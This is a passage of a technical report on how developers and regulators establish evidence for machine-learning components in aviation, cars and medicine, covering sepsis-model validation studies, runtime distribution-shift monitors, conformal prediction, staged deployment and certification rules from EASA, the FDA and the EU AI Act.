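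Developers can make the same mistake when they match a safety dataset to operating conditions. Suppose the developer of the invented detector uses rough visibility readings to select approaches in thick fog. Thick fog is rarer than light fog, so many of the selected approaches will have been in light fog with a reading that was too low, making the test too easy. Checking the selection against the same readings would show a perfect match, so the developer needs a second, independent measurement of visibility for the selected approaches.

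### The Epic sepsis models

Medicine has the clearest record of how models perform outside the organization that developed them. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

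In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It caught sepsis in 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of those with sepsis.

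The two figures come from different hospitals, but they also measure different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, study co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition. The drop from around 0.8 to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of changing the hospital and changing what counts as a correct output, and the published figures cannot be used to separate them. This hardly matters to a hospital, which wants warning of sepsis that its staff have not yet noticed, but it matters a great deal to a certifier, because testing the model at more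 hospitals with the old definition would never have exposed the problem.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites tests of the same model at other hospitals, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including ones for unplanned readmission and missed appointments. The models generally performed worse than Epic's own figures indicated, and their performance varied widely.

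Some models do perform well at new sites. Duke University Hospital uses a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch, and a later study tested it at Summa Health, a community health system. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management in the Intensive Care Unit*, the test covered 205,005 visits to four emergency departments. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes the system's performance across health systems as strong and adds that such results are still uncommon.

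Epic's second version has also held up. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, starting as soon as each system switched the model on. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three test sites.

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
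|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At two of the four systems, the new model beat Epic's range. The old model, running silently on the same patients, reached only 0.65 to 0.84. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the new model is better at spotting infections present on arrival than those caught in hospital, which would explain why it did best where most cases began in the emergency department. If so, the mix of cases accounts for part of the difference between sites, and a shift in that mix can make a model look better as well as worse.

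Copying a threshold from one site to another is risky. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory but would catch fewer at Michigan, where a threshold of 14 is needed to catch 60%. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If those count as missed, the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

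These results do not show that a fixed model can move safely between hospitals, because all four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The study in effect tested four related models, and nobody knows how the untuned one would have performed. The definition of sepsis had also changed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the second version learns from Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, and Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3 to score it. Local tuning and the matching definition may each have contributed to the improvement, but the study cannot show how much.

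The alerts may also have changed which patients were counted as having sepsis. Under the study's version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if a clinician orders both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert can prompt those orders, so a patient who would otherwise have gone uncounted becomes a case, and the alert counts as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found that sepsis rates after the switch stayed in line with earlier years, when the hospitals were already using the old model's alerts, so a large effect from the change of model seems unlikely. But because both periods had alerts, the comparison cannot show how many recorded cases exist because of an alert. To find out, a hospital would have to run the model for a time without showing clinicians its alerts, and the four systems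 could not do that because their clinicians relied on the alerts to treat patients.

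## Monitoring in operation and renewing the evidence

The evidence behind an approval dates from before the component entered service, so someone has to check afterwards whether it still applies. EASA expects the developer to build in the means to do this. The system should check and record whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution, and whether the component's outputs and confidence stay within specified limits. It can check range from a single input but needs many inputs to check distribution.

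### Checking conditions against the ODD

An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the limits of the written domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a neural network that finds runways in landing images. The monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply in flight. It accepts an image only if six values lie within fixed ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can verify a rule this simple as they would ordinary software.

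Onboard sensors make the check almost instant. Weather data are slower because airports typically issue routine reports every half hour or hour, and fog can form between reports.

The monitor can check only conditions that are measured. The ODD in this study excludes fog and rain, but the dataset contains no weather records, so the monitor accepts a foggy image if the aircraft is in the right position. For the invented runway detector, an ODD monitor would not check for low sun because it isn't an ODD parameter. It would also accept fog at night on a wet runway unless the developer had narrowed the ODD to exclude that combination.

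### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector examines the input itself and flags anything unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues calculate four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fit a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and set cut-offs at the extremes, for example at 1%. In use, the detector flags an image if any property falls outside its cut-offs. Delay is rarely a problem, since *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that most detectors of this kind need at most a few milliseconds per image, though they may be less accurate as a result.

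Many detectors use the network's internal values instead of the image. Dario and colleagues treat these as a separate category, because an alarm could mean either that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has processed a familiar one incorrectly. Their detector groups the values behind correct detections in training and draws a box around each group. It then flags any detection whose values fall outside every box.

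The team tested all three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
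| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halve the number of errors that get through, but they reject 41% of the images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught errors in 8.2% of all images, instead of 9.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use. The last column shows that the network is also almost as unreliable on the images that pass as it was without any monitor.

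The team also corrupted the images artificially. In heavy fog, the image-property check rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on about 71%. A medium "frosted" blur nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6%, but the check rejected only slightly more of the blurred images (19.4%) than of the clean ones (19.1%). The blur evidently left the four properties within their usual ranges.

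Detectors based on a classifier's confidence can fail for a different reason. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, not whether the input came from another distribution. Such a detector would not flag a motorway that the network classifies as a runway with high confidence.

### When most alarms are false

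Dangerous conditions are often rare, so a monitor with high overall accuracy can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical detector adds a monitor to recognise fog at night on a wet runway. The monitor raises an alarm on 95% of approaches in that condition and on 5% of all others, so it is right on 95% of approaches overall. The table shows the results for 100,000 approaches.

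| Invented example | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at night, wet runway | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| All other approaches | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. Even when an alarm is correct, the detector still finds the runway four times in five. If the pilots disregard the detector at every alarm, the misses that reach them without warning fall from 60 to 39. But they also disregard a correct result about once in every 20 approaches, and they may well start to ignore the alarm.

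For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%. The developer could require the alarm to persist for 30 consecutive video frames, which adds a one-second delay at 30 frames a second. This would remove false alarms caused by brief glitches, but not those with a lasting cause, such as dirt on the lens.

### When detection is learnable

Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but there are theoretical limits to what any OOD detector can learn. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove one such limit in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends results they first published in 2022. If unfamiliar inputs may follow any distribution, no method that learns only from familiar data can approach the best achievable error in every case as its training data grow.

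Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is one reason. In the simplest version of the problem, let R_in be the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags, and R_out the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, the detector's error rate is

R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out

Learning is possible only if a single detector can bring both R_in and R_out to their minimum. Each can reach zero separately, since accepting every image makes R_in zero and rejecting every image makes R_out zero. But no detector can make both zero if the same image could come from either a familiar airport or a new one. The best compromise then depends on how often such images occur at the new airport, and the training data contain no information about that.

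Detection can fail even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that infinitely many pairs of such distributions fit any finite set of examples. An image that lies between two training images may be a familiar one missing from the sample or an unfamiliar one, and the training images do not determine which.

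Garov and Chaudhuri also give sufficient conditions for detection to be learnable. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Another is that the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and at least one has a smooth density, so the probability can't jump abruptly between neighbouring inputs. To know in advance how many examples are enough, the developer also needs a limit on the size of the region that familiar inputs occupy.

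Fang and colleagues find that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones.

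These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri note that existing detectors work reasonably well on standard benchmarks. In runway detection, the distance condition is plausible for a covered lens or the wrong camera, but not for fog, because fog thickens gradually, with no gap between the fog in the training data and the fog that hides the runway.

### Testing a window of recent data

A drift test compares a window of recent inputs with the reference data, so it can detect a change in the mix of conditions even when every individual input is familiar. The developer records some features of each input, such as the weather, image brightness or the component's outputs, and calculates how far their distribution has moved. Many companies use the population stability index (PSI):

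PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the reference data in bin i and qᵢ is the share of the window. The index is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2.

That rule would not protect the hypothetical detector at its new airport. Fog at night on a wet runway rises there from 0.1% to 1% of approaches, while ordinary fog falls from 4.9% to 4%. The miss rate almost quadruples, but the PSI over all four conditions is only 0.023.

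Counting approaches in the dangerous condition works better but takes time. An alarm that sounds at two or more such approaches in a window of 200 would sound falsely in 1.8% of windows and detect the shift in 59%. With a window of 1,000 and a threshold of four, the false-alarm rate would be similar, at 1.9%, and the alarm would detect the shift in 99% of windows. At 20 landings a day, the longer window takes 50 days to fill, and the detector will miss about two runways in that time. These figures assume that foggy nights occur independently, but they often come in spells.

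A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect a shift without waiting for a full window of data. It adds up each day's excess over the expected value, resets to zero if the total turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, so a large shift triggers it sooner than a small one. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes medical systems that use CUSUM charts and others that use sliding windows.

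Repeated testing produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run daily, will give a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days a month. If the developer tests 14 independent features a day at that rate, at least one test will give a false alarm on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real drift harder to detect.

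Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five kinds of drift test on 30 simulated days of income records without any drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on 12 days, and with 200 on 1.6 days. The index used ten bins, so 50 records leave about five in each, and chance alone changes the bins' shares a lot. Maximum mean discrepancy with default settings rarely raised false alarms but missed almost all the drift that Singh added in a second experiment. The detailed counts are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the experiment doesn't support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

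### How monitors perform on real shifts

Real data create difficulties that simulated days do not. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested detectors meant to signal a change in label frequency or in the correct outputs. The experimenters set the alarm thresholds on shuffled data, then ran the detectors on data in their original order. On two real data streams, 68% to 99% of runs produced false alarms. The causes were similarity between neighbouring items and real drift that the detectors were not meant to signal, in the inputs within each class. Setting the thresholds on data in their original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find the intended changes.

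In medicine, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used the appearance of COVID-19 in X-rays as a natural test of drift detection. Tracking a model's performance was a poor way to detect changes in its inputs, and how well drift tests worked depended heavily on sample size and patient features.

A larger study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, covered 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitoring detected shifts in demographics, hospital type, sources of admission and laboratory tests without labels. Retraining in response to drift alarms significantly improved the model during the pandemic. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, reports the gain over a model with fixed weights as 0.44 in AUC. That figure needs checking, because a gain that large would take a model from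 random guessing (0.5) to 0.94.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when a component is as accurate as before. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier represents an image as 1,024 numbers, from which its last layer calculates the outputs. The team made six changes to these numbers that the last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six changes, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

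Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes in brightness. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average change in the predicted probabilities best indicated how much the Brier score, which measures error in those probabilities, would worsen, but an internal signal best indicated the loss of AUC. The choice of monitor therefore depends on which kind of decline matters. The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers had failed the team's own quality threshold before the experiment began.

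The sensible response to a drift alarm is to label a random sample of recent inputs and measure the error rate, because retraining immediately could replace a model that was still working well.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

EASA also wants the system to indicate its confidence in each output. Conformal prediction does this by reporting a range of possible outputs that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The developer takes n labelled items that training did not use and calculates an error for each, such as the distance in pixels between the detected and true edges of the runway. The developer then sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one at rank

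(n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the acceptable failure rate. With 999 approaches and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If it is 14 pixels, the system reports every runway edge with a margin of 14 pixels on either side.

A new approach from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its error falls within the margin with at least 99% probability. This holds for any network and any distribution if the old and new approaches are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

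The guarantee holds on average over all approaches. Approaches in fog at night on a wet runway make up only 0.1% of the total, so the margin could be too small on every one of them and the guarantee would still hold.

Distribution shift removes even the average guarantee, because the new approaches are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The total variation distance between the invented detector's old operation and its new airport is 0.009, so the margin's failure rate there could rise from 1% to 1.9%. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the developer knows the new mix, weighting the old errors can restore the guarantee, but it can't correct for a change in the correct output for a given input.

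Christensen and colleagues use the same ranking to set the threshold for their data-derived ODD, so shift removes that guarantee too.

### Renewing the reference dataset

When operation has changed, the developer needs labelled data from current use. EASA asks for recordings detailed enough to establish the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it. The recordings should also show trends over longer periods. Keeping only the departures would bias the dataset, as triggered collection usually does, so the developer also needs to label a random sample of uneventful approaches.

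Labels can take a long time to arrive, especially in medicine. *TRIAGE* recommends watching indirect signs in the meantime, such as a change in the distribution of predicted risks, and periodically testing the model on newly collected patient data. It also warns that stable average results can hide a decline in the model's performance for one group of patients.

After incidents in which the invented detector misses five runways in low sun, the developer might add those approaches to the training data and retrain. The new version might then find all five runways only because it has memorised them. Keeping the approaches out of training doesn't solve the problem if the developer adjusts the detector until it finds those runways. In both cases the developer has used the five approaches to choose the new version, so its results on them no longer estimate how it will perform on others. The five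 approaches can still serve as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned.

To find out whether the fix works more widely, the developer needs new approaches in low sun, preferably at other airports. To claim a miss rate below 1% in that condition, the developer again needs 299 such approaches without a miss. Retraining may have worsened performance in other conditions, so the developer also needs a new random sample of at least 2,995 approaches from all operation. If the developer studied failures in the old test set to design the fix, that set needs replacing too. Monthly retraining would require new test data every month, which is a good reason to release fewer updates and test each one thoroughly.

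Smaller changes can invalidate the evidence too. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends fixing the model version for each release and recording the data and software behind it. Developers should reassess the performance claim after they retrain the model, change a threshold or alter how data reach the model. The certification rules determine whether the change needs new approval from the authority.

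### Staged deployment

Some evidence can come only from operation. In staged deployment, the developer starts with limited use and expands it when the results of each stage justify the next. The invented detector could first run silently while pilots land as usual, which would produce thousands of test approaches at no extra risk to passengers. Pilots could then use it in clear weather, and later in fog. Clear-weather landings provide no evidence about fog, no matter how many there are, so the detector has to keep running silently in conditions where pilots do not yet use it.

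The case for staged deployment is that real operation exposes the system to inputs as often as they actually occur, including conditions that nobody thought to list. Delay also prolongs avoidable harm if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo could not have shown its reduction in injury crashes without driving on public roads.

The objection is that the developer collects its evidence by exposing the public to risk. A system whose true failure rate is at the limit would fail three times on average during the trials needed to support that limit. At the death rate for human drivers in America, that means an average of three deaths in 275 million miles. Pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to take part in the test, and the developer receives much of the benefit.

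A rule that stops deployment at the first serious failure reduces this risk. If the true rate is ten times the limit, the first failure will come, on average, after a thirtieth of the planned trials. But that failure may be fatal, so staging is easiest to defend when something other than the new component, such as a pilot or a safety driver, limits the harm. When a safety driver takes over, however, nobody sees what the system would have done next.

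### What California asks companies to report

California applies staged deployment to automated vehicles, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Companies testing there used to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated system was switched off during a test, even when the driver was only being cautious. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has dropped this requirement. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which followed a last round of public comment in early 2026, explains that disengagement reports did not provide meaningful safety insights. A company with cautious drivers could report more disengagements than one with a worse system.

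Under the California DMV's revised rules, companies report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The industry had asked for the change, arguing that reports of routine disengagements were burdensome and hid the important cases.

The new reports should be easier to interpret, but they may leave out failures that matter for learned components. If a network fails to recognise a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time, every part of the car may have worked as built. It is unclear whether this counts as a malfunction, and the company makes the first judgement. The authority could reduce the problem by reviewing a random sample of all takeovers, which would cost companies less than reporting every one.

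The changes also require companies to supply operating data monthly or quarterly, and allow the DMV to demand details of particular incidents on public roads. The rules now define the immobilization of a driverless vehicle, which seems to cover the Waymo cars that blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut. Disengagement reports would not have included those cases because the cars had no test driver to take over.

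Applicants must describe their safety case and explain how the evidence supports it, but they don't have to submit all the evidence, which the California DMV notes can be highly technical and extensive. Testing permits still last two years. According to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, companies argued that this period should stay because the additional reporting would give the DMV enough oversight between renewals.

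## What certification rules accept as evidence

The main regimes for learned components require data suited to the intended use, but none sets how many test items a developer needs or how closely the items must match real operation. The developer proposes what counts as suitable, and an authority or assessor decides whether to accept it. The regimes also differ in legal force. A regulation binds everyone within its scope. Official guidance describes the evidence an authority expects, but a developer can usually propose another way to show compliance. An industry standard is voluntary until a law, a contract or an authority adopts it.

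### What EASA asks of the data

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives the most detail about data. Most of its numbered objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are early suggestions for meeting them. Under objective DA-04, the developer writes down the requirements the data must meet. These cover the data's origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness and representativeness, protection against corruption, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. They also cover timeliness, meaning confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use. For the invented runway detector, images taken before an airport replaced its runway lights could fail on timeliness even if they were accurate and correctly labelled.

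EASA's objective DM-07 requires the developer to check the data against the data requirements at every stage and to trace each dataset back to its source through reproducible steps. EASA wants the test set to come from real operation where possible, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example to cover conditions beyond the aircraft's normal speed and altitude limits. It makes an exception for surrogate models, networks that imitate a slower, high-fidelity simulation. Their test data can come entirely from that simulation.

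Objective DM-08 adds a second check, which the developer can finish only after the model has passed its tests on the aircraft's hardware. The developer reassesses the operational design domain (ODD) and confirms that the test set covers all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not define that level. Most concretely, it expects tests of the model to cover every pair of ODD parameters. Tests can do this without including an approach in fog at night on a wet runway, because that combines three parameters.

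EASA's concept paper sets no threshold because reliable information about the distributions of phenomena in the ODD is hard to obtain, which EASA calls one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness. Following the MLEAP project, EASA relies on expert judgement in most cases. Experts also review the ODD's parameters, their ranges and the relations between them. An expert who forgot low sun when reviewing the ODD will probably not notice that it is missing from the dataset, so a developer would benefit from giving the two reviews to different people.

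EASA does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls this an open question and proposes a set of processes for meeting them. Some freedom is reasonable, because images of runways and vibration data from bearings need different checks. But two developers could then meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength.

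### What EASA will not yet accept

Aviation authorities give each part of an aircraft's systems a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to D, where it would have minor effects, and E, where it would have none. EASA will at first accept components trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and components trained without labels only at level D. EASA says this is because operating experience is limited and there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives.

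The limit is also consistent with calculations of how much testing is needed. The hours below come from the zero-failure formula, and the failure limits are the usual ones for large aeroplanes.

| Level | Usual limit on failures | Hours without failure needed for 95% confidence | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 year |
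| B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 100 years |
| A | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A developer could therefore support a level C claim by running the component silently on an airline's fleet for a year, provided the flights are representative. Such a fleet could not support a claim at level A or B. This is a good reason to be cautious about raising the limit when the missing guidance is published, although EASA does not give it as a reason for the limit.

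EASA also excludes online learning, in which a component keeps learning during operation. Under objective LM-02, the developer confirms that the system cannot do this. The exclusion makes sense because a measured failure rate applies only to one set of weights. If the invented detector updated its weights every night, each day's version would be untested. Developers can still retrain a component on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

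### From concept paper to binding rules

Issue 2 is not law, and EASA states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that sets out how an applicant should deal with a special issue.

EASA then published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to its full title, as given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. An applicant who follows an acceptable means of compliance can expect the authority to accept the result, but may propose a different one.

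The proposal's data requirements stay close to those in Issue 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations will have to define the operational domain and ensure that their data "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". The proposal also keeps an initial limit on criticality and the exclusion of online learning. Its main change is to turn the concept paper's ideas into a general framework for all aviation sectors, which EASA also intends as a response to the EU AI Act.

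The framework is not yet binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said was planned for 2026, will connect the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA expects to amend binding regulations, including those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management and aerodromes, according to its terms of reference for this work.

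EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post from mefby, describes two further ideas in the new issue. If a component demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Developers could also run systems in "shadow operations" to collect data from real use. If the blog's account is right, the first idea departs from Issue 2, which allows no reduction in assurance level for parts inside a learned constituent (the package of hardware and software around a model). It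 would also require good data, because a developer who claims that the invented detector prevents more accidents than it causes has to estimate both numbers over real operation, and the number it causes depends heavily on foggy nights.

Developers are also waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. Working groups of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an American one, are writing it. One of the two chairs is Fateh Kaakai, a co-author of the work on characterising operational design domains. The groups missed their June 2026 publication target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and a document on reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027. The published standard will be voluntary unless authorities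 recognise it, as EASA already does with standards for ordinary airborne software.

### Road vehicles

Three voluntary documents shape the safety evidence for automated driving. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for safety of the intended functionality, sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The developer tests the known hazardous scenarios directly and estimates the remaining risk from unknown ones by methods such as long drives and randomised simulation. The standard calls for a criterion for acceptable risk and a target for the amount of validation, but the developer must choose and justify both.

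ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this thinking to AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset as something engineers specify, design, build, verify, validate and maintain, much like a mechanical part. It also calls for a safety analysis of how gaps or labelling errors in the dataset could lead to a dangerous output. This analysis usefully supplements a test of representativeness. For the invented detector, engineers would give priority to a shortage of foggy nights over a much larger shortage of clear mornings. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less consensus than a full international standard.

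UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 that Philip Koopman helped draft, requires a safety case for the whole automated vehicle. It lists many topics the case must address, including the data behind machine learning, but does not prescribe a test or a passing score. An independent assessor examines whether the argument and evidence are adequate.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, is binding on manufacturers seeking approval in the countries that apply it. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To obtain approval, the manufacturer submits its safety management to an audit, and the authority tests the system on tracks and roads. The regulation concentrates on the vehicle's behaviour and the company's safety management, not on the proportions of a dataset. The United States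 does not apply it, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. A UN working group has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026.

The European Union's regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, gives an unusually specific example of an acceptance criterion, an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Supporting that figure by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A manufacturer therefore cannot realistically show that it meets the figure with test drives before approval, and the regulation also relies on audits, scenario tests, simulation and reports from service.

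### Medical devices

In the United States, many medical devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Depending on the type of device, the company shows either that the device is reasonably safe and effective or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators set out principles for machine learning, including that datasets should represent the intended patient population and that test data should be independent of training data.

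The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends test data that reflect the patients, equipment and clinical settings in which the device will work. It also recommends reporting results with confidence intervals, both overall and for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, race and disease severity. Reviewers can then see poor results in any group the company has listed, even when the average is good. The company proposes the sample size and acceptable error rate, and FDA reviewers judge them in light of the device's purpose.

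The draft also recommends that the company explain how it determined the correct outputs, known in medicine as the reference standard. This can matter as much as the choice of patients. For example, Epic's first model received conflicting scores because evaluators used two different definitions of sepsis.

Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan for changes after authorisation. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. For example, a plan for a program that finds bleeding in brain scans could allow retraining for new scanners. The company could release the retrained version without a new application if that version reached a stated sensitivity on fresh test scans without raising more false alarms. A change outside the plan generally needs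 a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's final guidance on these plans, issued in December 2024, also covers changes that software makes automatically. The FDA is therefore more permissive than EASA about components that change in service, although it still expects the limits and tests to be fixed in advance. Such a plan depends on its supply of test data. If the company in the example used the same scans to judge twenty successive versions, the results would become less reliable, as they do with any reused test set. The plan should state when new scans will replace the old ones and who may see the results.

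### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for AI systems classed as high-risk to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The developer judges these qualities in view of the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete, without qualification, which no large dataset could achieve. The final wording leaves "sufficiently" undefined. European standards bodies are writing standards that define the requirements in more detail. Once the EU has formally recognised these standards, developers who follow them will be legally presumed to comply.

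Article 10 also requires the data to take account of the particular geographical, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. This partly addresses distribution shift. A developer who moved the hypothetical detector to the foggier airport could not rely only on a dataset that matched the old airports.

Another sentence allows developers to meet the requirements with a combination of datasets. The developer of the hypothetical detector could therefore submit datasets A and B, one for the overall miss rate and the other for rare conditions.

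Developers must also look for biases in their data. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links this duty to the agency's objective on avoiding unfair bias, but the text it quotes covers biases that affect people's health and safety as well as those that lead to discrimination. Under that wording, having too little data from foggy nights could count as a bias even though it is not unfair to any group of passengers.

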